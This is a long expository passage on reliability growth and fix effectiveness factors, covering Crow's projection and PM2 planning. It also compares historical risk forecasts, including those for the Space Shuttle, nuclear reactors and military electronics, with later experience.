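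In Wilson and Quigley's 2015 example, a project could save money and time by stopping once it meets its reliability target. All nine tasks would cost 165 units and take 67 units of time. In the best order, the first four tasks would cost 63 units, take 24 units of time and give an 82% chance of reaching the target. Adding a fifth would raise the chance to 97% and the total cost to 109 units. These percentages rely on the approximation with the printed error, so they only illustrate what a manager could learn before paying for any tests.

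Wilson and colleagues compared every order of nine tasks in 102 seconds on an ordinary computer, but doing the same for 15 tasks would take 11.7 years. Their faster method calculates the exact score for only 100 orders and has about a 75% chance of finding the best one. Missing it would hardly matter in their example, because the ten orders that the method ranks highest have almost identical scores. All ten begin with the same four tasks, so a manager could start with those and schedule the rest according to when staff and test rigs are available.

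## Estimating how much a planned fix will gain

The formula for expected reliability after a set of tests assumed perfect fixes, but a fix often removes only part of the problem. A harder pump seal might resist fine grit and still leak when coarse sand gets in. Reliability engineers allow for this with a fix effectiveness factor, d, the fraction by which a fix reduces the rate of the failure mode it addresses. If a seal leaks 6 times in 1,000 hours and the fix has a factor of 0.8, the team expects 1.2 leaks in the next 1,000 hours. The factor applies to the rate without the fix, so a designer who estimates that rate with the new seal in mind would count the benefit of the fix twice.

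*Reliability Growth Management* (MIL-HDBK-189C, 2011), a US Department of Defense handbook, is a standard guide to these factors. It defines a fix as a change to the design, the manufacturing process, or the way people operate or maintain the product. Replacing a worn seal with an identical one is only a repair and doesn't change the failure rate.

In the handbook, an A mode is a failure mode that the team will not correct, and a B mode is one that the team will correct if it appears. A modes often occur in bought-in parts or older equipment that the team can't redesign. A modes limit the possible gain. If they cause 5 failures in every 1,000 hours, the MTBF cannot exceed 200 hours, however well the engineers fix everything else.

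### Two meanings of a factor of 0.7

An engineer who gives a factor of 0.7 may mean that the fix will certainly cut the failure rate by 70%, or that it has a 70% chance of removing the problem and will otherwise do nothing. These two meanings give the same expected failure rate but different reliabilities.

Take the concern about grit, for which the gritty-water trial and a perfect fix gave an expected reliability of 0.84. A pump with the uncorrected fault has a 20% chance of surviving the year. If the fix works completely or not at all, the expected reliability is

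0.5 + (0.2 × 0.2) + 0.3 × [0.7 + (0.3 × 0.2)] ≈ 0.77.

The three terms cover no fault, a fault that the trial misses (probability 0.2), and a fault that it reveals (0.3). If the fix always cuts the failure rate by 70%, a pump with the fault then has a 0.2^0.3, or 62%, chance of surviving the year, and the total is only about 0.73.

The handbook's definition is the reduction in the rate. An analyst should still ask which meaning the engineer intends, because it affects how the team should interpret later tests. One more leak from grit would prove that an all-or-nothing fix had failed, but an occasional leak would be consistent with a partial fix.

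### From the power law to Crow's projection

In a 2015 report for the US National Academies, a panel of the National Research Council traces reliability growth modelling to Duane, who studied development tests of aircraft accessories in 1964. When Duane plotted the cumulative number of failures against test time, with both on logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line. Crow turned this pattern into a statistical model in 1974, and US Army analysts popularised it. The expected number of failures by time t is

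k × t^g,

where k sets the scale and g the rate of improvement. (Engineers usually write g as β, but it has nothing to do with the beta factor.) If g is below 1, failures become less frequent as the test goes on. The failure rate at the end of a test with N failures in T hours is then g × N/T. In one of the handbook's examples, a system fails 56 times in 400 hours and g is 0.927. The average MTBF over the test is 7.1 hours, but the MTBF at the end is 7.7.

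This power-law model covers fixes that engineers have already made during the test. Often they save most of their fixes for a pause after the test, and the managers want to know how much better the product will be when testing resumes. Crow's projection formula for that case is

new failure rate = N_A/T + Σ (1 − dᵢ)Nᵢ/T + d̄ × h.

N_A is the number of A-mode failures, Nᵢ is the number of failures from B mode i, and dᵢ is the factor for that mode's fix. The average factor is d̄, and h is the rate at which new B modes are appearing at the end of the test.

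Suppose the cooling unit runs for 1,000 hours and has 5 A-mode failures and 13 B-mode failures:

| B mode | Failures in the test | Factor | Expected in the next 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal leaks | 6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Pump fails to start | 4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Pressure sensor drifts | 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Connector works loose | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The 18 failures give an MTBF of 56 hours before the fixes. The first two terms of the formula give (5 + 3.5)/1,000, or 0.0085 per hour, which is an MTBF of 118 hours. If new B modes are appearing at 0.003 per hour, the last term adds 0.675 × 0.003, or about 0.0020 per hour, which lowers the MTBF to 95 hours.

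### The failure modes that the test missed

The last term is necessary because the modes seen in a test look more frequent than they are. A B mode that occurs once in 2,000 hours on average will probably not occur in a 1,000-hour test, and if it occurs once, it will look twice as frequent as it is. Across many modes these errors balance. The 13 failures therefore give a fair estimate of the combined rate for all B modes, seen and unseen, but too high an estimate for the four the team saw.

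Let λ_B be the rate for all B modes and h the part of it that comes from unseen ones. The team can only fix the rest. With the same factor d for every fix and an A-mode rate of λ_A, the new failure rate is

λ_A + λ_B − d(λ_B − h) = λ_A + (1 − d)λ_B + dh.

Crow's formula has the same form, with a separate factor for each mode the team has seen. Leaving out the last term means assuming that the team has also found and fixed the unseen modes. The 118 hours is therefore what the handbook calls the growth potential, the MTBF the unit would reach if testing eventually revealed every B mode and the fixes worked as well as expected.

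An analyst can estimate h from the times at which each B mode first appeared. If m modes appeared at times tᵢ, Crow's method gives

g = m / Σ ln(T/tᵢ) and h = m × g/T.

First failures at 60, 200, 500 and 800 hours make the sum 5.34, so g is 0.75 and h is 0.003. If all four had occurred in the first 100 hours, h would be much lower, because a long period without new failure modes suggests that few remain.

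Four modes are far too few for a reliable estimate. A 90% confidence interval for g runs from about 0.26 to 1.45, which corresponds to an MTBF of 80 to 109 hours even if every factor is exactly right. The Department of Defense gives no minimum number of modes, but advises plotting the count of new modes against test time to check for a regular curve.

The choice of curve matters too. The handbook has a simulated example with 10 A-mode failures and 32 B-mode failures from 16 modes in 400 hours. The average factor is 0.72. The table shows the handbook's two projections and the results of two other ways of estimating h from the same data.

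| Estimate of the unseen B modes | h per hour | Projected MTBF in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0 | 22.4 |
| Number of modes seen exactly once, divided by T | 0.015 | 18.1 |
| Curve from the PM2 planning model | 0.024 | 16.2 |
| Power law | 0.032 | 14.8 |

The second row uses the number of modes that appear exactly once. If each mode has a constant rate, the expected number is h × T. Six of the 16 modes appeared exactly once. A team can do this check in a minute without a curve. All three corrections lower the projection considerably, but by different amounts.

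### When engineers fix some modes during the test

Crow's formula assumes that engineers make all the fixes after the test ends. If they fix the seal after 300 hours, its failure rate is no longer constant, so dividing its failures by 1,000 hours doesn't give a meaningful rate. An extended version of the model separates B modes fixed during the test from those fixed afterwards. The modes fixed during the test need no factors, because the later part of the test already includes the effect of those fixes. In the handbook's example, the MTBF at the end of the test is 7.7 hours, and the delayed fixes raise the projected MTBF to 10.8 hours.

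The extended model can make new failure modes seem to appear faster than they really do. Engineers naturally deal with early problems during the test and postpone the ones that appear near the end, so the postponed modes all have late first failures. The decision to postpone a fix should therefore not depend on when the mode appeared.

Managers can also change the result by moving a mode from A to B. Sometimes this is an honest change of plan, for example when a fix that looked too expensive becomes worth its price after a fourth failure. But managers whose project has just missed its target can also improve its projection by promising more fixes, so a reviewer should ask whether the project has the money and staff to make them.

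### Where the factors come from

Engineers usually estimate the factors by judgement, based on what they know about the cause of the failure and the proposed change. The handbook therefore calls the result a "projection" to distinguish it from reliability demonstrated by test data alone.

The handbook also gives historical figures from a 1990 Army study. The average factor for a whole system ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, with a mean of 0.70 and a median of 0.71. Factors for single fixes vary more, from 0.46 to 0.92 in the simulated example. The handbook adds that software fixes may be more effective. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference*, a software manual, still suggests 70% for planning when a company has no average from its own earlier programmes.

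For the cooling unit, lowering every factor by 0.2 reduces the projected MTBF from 95 to 80 hours. An error of that size is plausible. Brown's 2009 University of Maryland doctoral dissertation, *Development and Validation of Methodology for Fix Effectiveness Projection During Product Development*, reports that engineers' estimates of these factors are often inaccurate and mostly optimistic. Motivational bias may be part of the reason, since the person who designs a fix often also judges it.

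Brown's remedy is to ask about the circumstances of the fix. The method identifies influences that help or hinder an engineer in solving a problem, and a Bayesian network uses them to predict the factor. For the cooling unit, one influence might be whether the engineers reproduced the leak on a test rig before they changed the seal. Brown tried the method on products from different industries and found that it consistently had less error than unstructured estimates. Any structured questioning, such as asking several engineers privately for a range, might have achieved some of that reduction.

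A company can also check its own engineers' factors against what happened after each fix, but a single failure mode provides very little information. Suppose the pump fails to start 4 times in 1,000 hours before a fix and once in 1,000 hours after it. The obvious estimate of the factor is 0.75, but a 90% confidence interval runs from a 99% reduction in failures to almost a doubling.

Pooling many fixes gives a more precise estimate, but before-and-after counts overstate the gain. The four B modes in the cooling unit caused 13 failures, while their true rates, after subtracting the rate of the unseen modes, add up to about 10 per 1,000 hours. If the engineers changed nothing and repeated the test, these modes would probably cause about 10 failures, and the company would credit the engineers with a 23% reduction. For a fair comparison, it needs to make the same subtraction from the "before"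 count.

The fix used in a test may also differ from the one customers get. Engineers often clamp or patch a prototype to keep the test going and design the production version later. Even if the patch works well, the team still has to test the production part.

### Fixes that fail together

Brown found that the success of one fix is related to the success of another, although projection methods usually assume the two are unrelated. Brown built a combined network for two fixes to show how strong the dependence is. It could arise because the same engineers work on all the fixes, with the same deadline and test equipment.

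Suppose there is a 2/3 probability that the cooling team had enough time to investigate causes properly. If it did, each fix has an 80% chance of working, but if the team was rushed, each has a 50% chance. Before any results are in, each fix therefore has a 70% chance of working. If the first one fails, the probability that the team was rushed rises from 33% to 56%, and the chance that the next fix works falls to 63%. A failed seal fix is therefore a reason to look again at the pump and sensor fixes.

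Dependence also makes the projection less certain. Suppose the error in each of the four factors has a standard deviation of 0.15. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and a 90% range for the unit's MTBF is about 83 to 111 hours. If all four factors are wrong by the same amount, the range is 77 to 124 hours. Neither range includes uncertainty about the failure counts or the unseen modes.

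The effect is larger for a product with many fixes. For n equally important modes with a correlation r between the errors, the standard deviation of the average factor is

0.15 × √[(1 − r)/n + r].

With 16 modes, this is about 0.04 if the errors are independent and 0.11 if their correlation is 0.5. An analyst who assumes independence when the correlation is 0.5 would make the projection look nearly three times as precise as it is. General optimism does even more harm because it moves every factor in the same direction, so it does not average out however many fixes there are.

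### Updating a factor after the next test

Bayes' rule lets a team treat each factor as unknown and learn about it from the next test. The seal leak had a rate of 0.006 per hour before the fix. The engineers give a 25% chance that its factor is 0.5, a 50% chance that it is 0.7 and a 25% chance that it is 0.9. For these three factors, the expected numbers of leaks in the next 1,000 hours are 3, 1.8 and 0.6.

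| Leaks in the next 1,000 hours | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.7 | Factor 0.9 | Average factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.70 |
| None | 5% | 36% | 59% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 40% | 57% | 4% | 0.63 |

The calculation treats the earlier rate as known. If the team gave that rate a distribution too, a leak-free test would also be evidence that the seal was never as bad as it looked, so the factor would rise less.

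The factor also applies to single-use equipment, such as a missile, where it reduces the probability of failure instead of the failure rate. If two failure modes have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05, and both fixes have a factor of 0.7, the reliability rises from 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 to 0.970 × 0.985 = 0.955. *Methodology for Evaluating Reliability Growth Programs of Discrete Systems* (Hall, 2008) develops classical and Bayesian procedures for estimating such gains from test results, whether engineers make the fixes at once or delay them until the end of a test phase. Hall also worked on confidence intervals and used simulation to study the model's accuracy.

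*Methodology for Assessing Reliability Growth Using Multiple Information Sources* (Wayne, 2013) adds information from outside the growth test to the prior for the system's reliability. This information can come from component tests, older failure records and physical models of how particular parts fail.

### When a fix causes a new fault

All these formulas assume that a fix never creates a new failure mode, but engineers know from experience that it can. For example, a stiffer seal may stop a leak but increase friction, so that the motor overheats.

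A team can add this risk to Crow's formula. Suppose each of the cooling unit's four fixes has a 10% chance of introducing a fault that causes 0.002 failures per hour. The expected addition is 4 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0008 failures per hour, which lowers the projected MTBF from 95 to 88 hours. This projection uses the average addition, but there is a 66% chance that the fixes introduce no fault and the MTBF stays at 95 hours. With one new fault it falls to 80 hours, the same as if every factor had been 0.2 too high.

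The Department of Defense warns that this risk grows when engineers put off fixes until the end of a test, because no testing is left to reveal a fix that fails or causes new problems. It recommends allowing for lower effectiveness when fixes are delayed this way. A projection should therefore use lower effectiveness factors for fixes that will not be tested again than for fixes with another 1,000 hours of testing ahead. Starting work on a fix before the cause of the failure is clear can also make the fix less effective.

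### Planning the test programme

Engineers also use fix effectiveness factors before testing starts, to plan how much the product should improve and by when. The Planning Model based on Projection Methodology (PM2) uses the same reasoning as the formula above, but the team has to assume all the inputs. The rate at which new B modes appear after t hours is

h(t) = λ_B / (1 + ct),

where c is a constant that makes the planned curve reach the goal at the end of the test. By then, the test must have revealed modes that account for this share of the B-mode failure rate:

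(1 − initial MTBF / goal MTBF) / (S × d).

S is the share of the initial failure rate that comes from B modes, which the handbook calls the management strategy. The growth potential is

initial MTBF / (1 − S × d).

In the handbook's example, a system starts with an MTBF of 25 hours and has a goal of 90. S is 0.95 and d is 0.80, so the test must reveal 0.722/0.76, or 95%, of the B-mode failure rate. The MTBF rises to 42, 73 and then 90 hours, each time after a pause for refurbishment. The planners assume that a fix will be ready for a pause only if the failure occurs at least four months before it. They expect the MTBF to drop by 10%, to 81 hours, when soldiers use the system under more realistic conditions. That should leave enough margin to demonstrate a requirement of 65 hours with 80% confidence.

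The growth potential in this example is 104 hours, so the goal is 86% of the most that the fixes could achieve, above the 60% to 80% that the handbook recommends. If the average factor turned out to be 0.70, the historical mean, the growth potential would be only 75 hours, and no amount of testing would raise the MTBF to 90. If the test still revealed 95% of the B-mode failure rate, the MTBF would be 68 hours, or 61 after the 10% drop. The system would then miss its requirement because somebody chose a factor that was 0.1 too high before the first test.

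A higher initial MTBF would give more margin than a longer test. The growth potential is proportional to the initial MTBF, so at a factor of 0.70, raising the initial MTBF from 25 to 31 hours through more careful design would bring the growth potential back above 90 hours. In the handbook's historical data, systems began testing at an average of 30% of their mature MTBF, with a range of 15% to 47%.

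In June 2011 the US Army required growth curves based on PM2 for its largest acquisition programmes, and for some smaller ones where reliability was important in operation, though its test command could approve another method. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also asked for a growth curve in each programme's test plan, but did not specify a method.

### The panel's verdict

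The National Academies panel accepted growth models for planning, provided that the assumed improvement is plausible given experience with similar systems. Little is known about a system before development, so no other method is clearly better. The panel also accepted the models for tracking progress during tests if analysts check the assumptions, but it doubted that the models did better than ordinary regression.

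The panel objected most strongly to forecasting. It did not support using growth models without comprehensive validation to predict when a system will reach its requirement or how reliable the system will be at a given date. It expected such validation to show regularly that the models cannot predict beyond the very near future.

One reason is that hours of testing are a poor guide to reliability when the conditions change. In the panel's example, engineers test a system in the cold, fix the faults they find, and then test it in the heat. The measured reliability may fall even though the design has improved. The power law also describes the product as improving continuously, even during weeks when nobody changes it. It implies that the failure rate will eventually approach zero, which is impossible if some A modes remain.

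Crow's projection extends only one step ahead, from the end of a test to the product after the next round of fixes, so the objection to long-range forecasts applies to it less. The panel's narrower criticisms are that such projections are too high if they ignore unseen failure modes, had no accepted method for calculating confidence bounds, and rest on subjective factors. If a system has fallen well short of its target, the panel wrote, the subjective factors limit how far a projection can demonstrate that the fixed system complies. It suggested independent engineering analysis or further tests instead.

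That seems right for deciding whether to accept a system. But a project manager who has just seen 18 failures in 1,000 hours has to decide what to do before anyone can test the fixes. The MTBF of 56 hours excludes the effect of the fixes, and the figure of 118 hours excludes failure modes that haven't yet been seen. The Department of Defense considers projection especially useful for programmes in difficulty, because it lets managers compare alternatives.

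For such decisions, the manager can work out how wrong the factors would have to be to change the choice. In the cooling unit, lowering all four factors by 0.1 adds 0.001 per hour to the failure rate. If the requirement is 80 hours, the plan meets it unless the engineers have overestimated the factors by about 0.2 on average. If the requirement is 100 hours, the plan falls short even if their estimates are right. Raising every factor by 0.05 would close the gap, but the fixes would have to work better than the engineers estimated. Fixing an A mode that caused two of the five failures would also close the gap, without relying on that.

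Software now makes it easier to replace assigned factors with evidence. According to ReliaSoft's *Effectiveness Factors for Multi Phase Data*, if an analyst records when a delayed fix went in, the model can estimate its effect from the failures before and after. ReliaSoft's *Test for Fix Effectiveness* describes a statistical test by Crow for whether a group of fixes has lowered the failure rate between two phases. Both methods still need a long second test. If the cooling unit's fixes work as projected, another 1,000 hours should bring about 11 failures instead of 18, but a drop at least that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time even if the fixes had achieved nothing.

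## How early forecasts compared with later experience

A forecast can be wrong because the model omits a failure mode, because a listed mode has the wrong probability, or because a fix or safeguard works less well than the engineers assumed. Telling these errors apart requires the original forecast, a record of what happened and an investigation of the causes. Few projects have left all three, and the Space Shuttle is the best documented of those that have.

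### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. NASA lost Challenger and its crew on the 25th flight, in 1986, and Columbia and its crew in 2003.

Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a NASA official later said the agency's estimate before the accident had been 1 in 10,000.

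*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, lists two more early forecasts. The company J. H. Wiggins used engineering judgement for its 1982 forecast, while the analyst R. K. Weatherwax relied more on failure data in 1983. The last two columns of the table are calculated from each forecast, assuming the risk is the same on every flight.

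| Forecast by | Chance of loss per flight | Chance of a loss in 25 flights | Losses expected in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% | 0.001 |
| J. H. Wiggins | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.25% to 2.5% | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 22% | 1.4 |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 52% | 3.9 |

Two losses in 135 flights are consistent with either of the bottom two rows, but would be an extraordinary coincidence under the managers' figure.

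Rocket records available at the time supported the higher figures. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, so even a 1-in-100 risk for each meant a risk of about 1 in 50 from the boosters alone. NASA officials objected that the records came from uncrewed rockets, and that with people on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

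NASA later used the Shuttle's final risk model to estimate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight. Flight software errors contributed only 1 in 600 to this risk (Orr, 2015). The news site collectSPACE reported slightly higher figures from a NASA study, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. Those figures imply an average of 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, when NASA had one. At those rates, there would be at most one loss about a quarter of the time, so the record doesn't contradict the reassessment. However, the reassessment is a model's estimate, and the model's builders knew about both accidents.

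Engineers had already identified the failure modes behind both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. They knew that the rubber O-rings in the boosters could fail in the cold, and that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter. The main error was therefore in estimating how likely these failures were. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman argued that the erosion was a warning, because the designers had not expected any. The formula that officials used to predict erosion also fit its own data poorly, with some measurements twice the predicted value.

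A better model would have reduced the error in the risk estimate for the Challenger flight, but not eliminated it. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk just before the flight was about five times what a detailed probabilistic assessment would have found with the knowledge of the time. With a true risk of 1 in 10, such an assessment would have given about 1 in 50. That is a serious error, but much smaller than that of the managers, whose figure was too low by a factor of 10,000.

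The reassessment also found that the redesign after Challenger reduced the risk by about 40%. NASA later stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, to comply with a federal directive. More debris then hit the orbiter, and the risk rose by about 80%. Hamlin found that the risk changed in steps rather than along the smooth curve of a reliability growth model, and that it barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes.

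Later forecasts were closer to experience, but they did not improve steadily. Immediately after Challenger, a contractor's study for NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 78 per flight. This implied 1.4 losses over the remaining 110 flights, and NASA had one. Later assessments gave 1 in 131 in 1995 and 1 in 234 in 1998. The 1998 analysis made a structural error by not integrating the Shuttle's separate elements, and five years later foam from one element, the tank, punctured the wing of another, the orbiter.

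### The first flights of new rockets

Launch records provide a comparison for the Shuttle's early risk. Benjamin and colleagues counted failures for 19 rocket families that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Five of the 19 first launches failed. In the 15 families with at least five launches, 28% of the first five launches failed (21 of 75), compared with 7% of all 3,665 launches.

A forecaster who applied the long-run rate to a new rocket would put the chance of five successes in a row at 70%. Based on the early record, the chance is only 19%. Soyuz and Atlas, both developed in a hurry during the Cold War, account for six of the 21 early failures. Excluding both rockets, the early failure rate is still 23%.

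Previous experience with the technology seems to reduce the early risk. The American Thor rocket failed in 5 of its first 10 launches. Engineers then replaced its unreliable parts to make the Delta, which failed in 1 of its first 5. In the rocket families that Benjamin and colleagues examined closely, the chance of failure typically halved after about 40 flights, as operators found and corrected the causes. Nobody had made a probabilistic forecast for most of these rockets, so the records show how much they improved but not how much of the early risk a good analyst could have foreseen.

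Early flights of new rockets are still not routine. By early 2026, SpaceX's Starship had made 11 test flights with mixed results and had not reached orbit, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* (2026). Those were development flights, so their failure rate cannot be compared directly with that of rockets carrying customers' satellites.

### Core melts in nuclear reactors

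The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, was the first detailed probabilistic assessment of reactor safety. It used fault trees and related methods to forecast one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 years and had three accidents with melted cores, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one in 5,000 years, four times the forecast rate. If the forecast had been right, the chance of three or more such accidents in that time would have been about 4%.

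According to Benjamin and colleagues, two of the three accidents had causes that the study left out. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate instruments to diagnose the problem. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses of the time did not cover. Only Fukushima came from a known type of risk, and one such accident in 15,000 years is close to the forecast. On this reading, the model's numbers were reasonable, but its structure was incomplete.

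The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the study's forecast was for reactors in the United States and Chernobyl was a Soviet design. Counting Fukushima as one accident, although more than one reactor there melted down, makes the forecast look better. Benjamin and colleagues also note that the first two accidents happened within 4,000 reactor-years, ten times the forecast rate. However, ending a count soon after an accident always makes the rate look high.

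### Predicted and measured lives of electronics

Electronic equipment fails often enough that forecasts of its reliability can be tested properly. Many of these forecasts come from MIL-HDBK-217, a military handbook whose method adds up adjusted failure rates for parts, or from methods based on it. The comparisons that Peter and colleagues collected include both overestimates and underestimates of reliability.

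Among 14 computer and aviation products, the measured mean time between failures (MTBF) ranged from 0.54 to 12.2 times the predicted one, and 12 of the products did better than predicted. The highest ratio was for an aircraft's yaw damper, which had a predicted MTBF of 4,600 hours and achieved 55,993. The lowest was for an audio selector, which achieved 6,706 hours against a predicted 12,400. Peter and colleagues write that office workstations and PC servers exceeded their predictions by three orders of magnitude, but their table gives ratios of only 11.8 and 7.5.

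Military equipment was usually less reliable than predicted. In a 2013 survey of US defence systems, Army analysts found that the predicted mean time between failures was 1.2 to 218 times the figure demonstrated in tests or service. *Analysis of the Reliability Disparity and Reliability Growth Analysis* (Er, 2005) cites ratios of 2.3 for transport aircraft, 5 for airborne radar, 9.1 for fighters and more than 20 for avionics.

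A 1987 test of candidate Army radios is especially useful because nine vendors had made predictions for the same type of product:

| Vendor | Predicted MTBF in hours | Observed MTBF in hours | Predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 | 8.3 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 | 17 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 | 0.85 |
| D | 2,000 | 624 | 3.2 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 | 39 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 | 0.33 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 | 5.2 |
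| H | 2,840 | 1,160 | 2.4 |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 | 0.85 |

Two predictions were within 15% of the result, and vendor F's radio lasted three times as long as predicted. The other six predictions were too optimistic.

Much of the optimism probably arises because the method covers only part failures. In two surveys that Peter and colleagues cite, parts caused only 22% and 16% of failures in electronic systems. A prediction that was exactly right about part failures but left out all others would give an MTBF between 4.5 and 6.3 times too high.

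Outdated part data can cause the opposite error, making predictions too pessimistic. Engineers who can't find a new component in the handbook have to use the closest older one, which may be much less reliable. The two errors can cancel, so the good predictions for vendors C and I may be partly luck. Only a breakdown of the radios' failures by cause could show whether they were.

### Defence systems that missed their requirements

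A supplier who accepts a reliability requirement implies that the product can meet it, although the requirement itself is not a forecast. According to the National Research Council's *Recent DoD Efforts to Enhance System Reliability in Development* (2015), the Pentagon's annual test reports from 2006 to 2011 showed that a large share of systems, often as high as 50%, failed to reach their required reliability in operational tests. The head of testing blamed poorly defined requirements, developers who did not understand how troops would use and maintain the equipment, contracts without incentives for reliability, and poor tracking of progress.

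In a 2010 survey of programmes, 90% of those with recently approved test plans intended to collect and report reliability data, but the share of systems that met their requirements had still not improved significantly. One possible reason is that defence systems take 10 to 15 years to develop, so test results from around 2010 partly reflected decisions made in the 1990s.

More recent official findings concern individual systems. FlightGlobal reported that the Pentagon judged a new Navy radar jammer unsuitable for operational missions in its test report for fiscal year 2025, mainly because of the jammer's poor reliability. The jammer performed at least as well as its predecessor against the threats used in open-air tests. One case can't show whether the overall share has changed since 2011.

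Assuming that problems will be mitigated is particularly dangerous in defence projects, because managers can count on fixes that nobody has tested. Er describes the Hunter drone, which the US Army urgently needed and fielded without the normal development phase. Several were lost to various failures, and the Army ended production. Er also analysed a combat system whose two subsystems went through three phases of testing and correction. Both subsystems reached their predicted reliability in the final estimates. Er recommends conservative effectiveness factors for delayed fixes.

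### NASA's allowance for unknown risks

Project managers at NASA routinely add reserves to estimates of cost and mass, but the agency had not required a similar margin for the probability of an accident. NASA (2014) published guidance on such margins in the second volume of its *System Safety Handbook*. Benjamin and colleagues, who worked on the method, call the missing part "unknown and underappreciated" risk, which covers both omitted failure modes and known ones with probabilities that are too low. They express it as a multiple, k, of the calculated risk:

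total risk = calculated risk × (1 + k).

| k | When to use it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and the risk has levelled off | Four launch systems after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule | Delta |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure with cost and schedule as important as safety, or new technology under significant pressure but with safety first | Atlas, and the Shuttle if its later improvements had been in place |
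| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | Shuttle |
| Up to 9 | New technology, extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Soyuz |

If the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 100 and k is 4, the calculated risk must be no more than 1 in 500. The cooling unit's calculated failure probability was 0.0033, and even a k of 1 would double the forecast to 0.0066. The earlier allowance for "all other causes", based on the company's old fault trees, added only 0.0006. That allowance covered causes missing from the tree, whereas k also covers listed causes that engineers have underestimated.

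The argument for a multiple is that many corrections protect against more than the failure that prompted them. After Columbia, for example, crews inspected the orbiter in space for foam damage, and these inspections also revealed damage from meteoroids. A project that works hard on its known risks should therefore reduce some of the unknown ones too, unless its engineers fix each listed problem as narrowly as possible.

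The values of k are based on a handful of programmes, and a team choosing one has to judge its own management and time pressure. A larger problem is that the method multiplies whatever figure the team supplies. With a k of 4, the Shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000 would have become 1 in 20,000, which is still far too low. Benjamin and colleagues say that the guidance applies only when the calculated risk comes from a full assessment and is consistent with experience of similar systems. Without these conditions, a team could reduce its margin by leaving failure modes out of the model.

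### How little a clean record proves

A run of successes is seldom long enough to test an estimate of a small probability. Before 1986, the estimates for the Shuttle's main engines differed almost as widely as those for the whole vehicle. NASA managers put the chance of an engine failure on a mission at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's engineers at 1 in 300. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

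Feynman roughly estimated the failure rate of the Space Shuttle's main engines from their test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that at least one more surprise would appear in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this gives a 1 in 500 chance of a surprise per engine per mission.

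No main engine destroyed a Shuttle in 135 missions. The probability of that record would be 64% if the chance of such a loss were 1 in 300 per mission, and 26% if it were 1 in 100, so the record can't show which engineers were right. NASA also kept improving the engines, so the later flights did not test the versions the engineers had assessed.

NASA's latest crewed rocket has an even shorter record. Before Artemis II flew around the Moon, John Honeycutt, who chaired its management team, said that historically only one new rocket in two had succeeded, though he thought his team was in a much better position, as Scientific American reported. He gave no figure for this mission, and KRDO, a television station, noted that NASA had published such figures in the Shuttle era. The mission launched on April 1, 2026, and was only the second flight of its rocket and capsule together, according to The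 Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*. The crew came home, as Dobrijevic (2026) reports in *Artemis II astronaut Victor Glover reveals his toughest challenge before moon mission*. A single success would be expected if the chance of success were 99 in 100, and unsurprising if it were one in two. Without a published forecast, the results of later flights cannot be compared with what was predicted.

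The sample of known forecasts is also biased, which probably makes experts look more optimistic than they are. Investigators search the files after a disaster, while forecasts for machines that worked well usually remain in the files. The avionics that outlasted their predictions partly offset this bias, as do the forecasts for the robotic submarine Nereid Under Ice, which implied more losses than occurred.

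Good outcome data may also become scarcer. The Pentagon's testing office oversaw between 237 and 266 programmes in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Legis1 reports that it oversaw 173 in 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in June 2026 that staff cuts at the testing office increased the chance of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls.

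### Whether poor numbers can still give useful rankings

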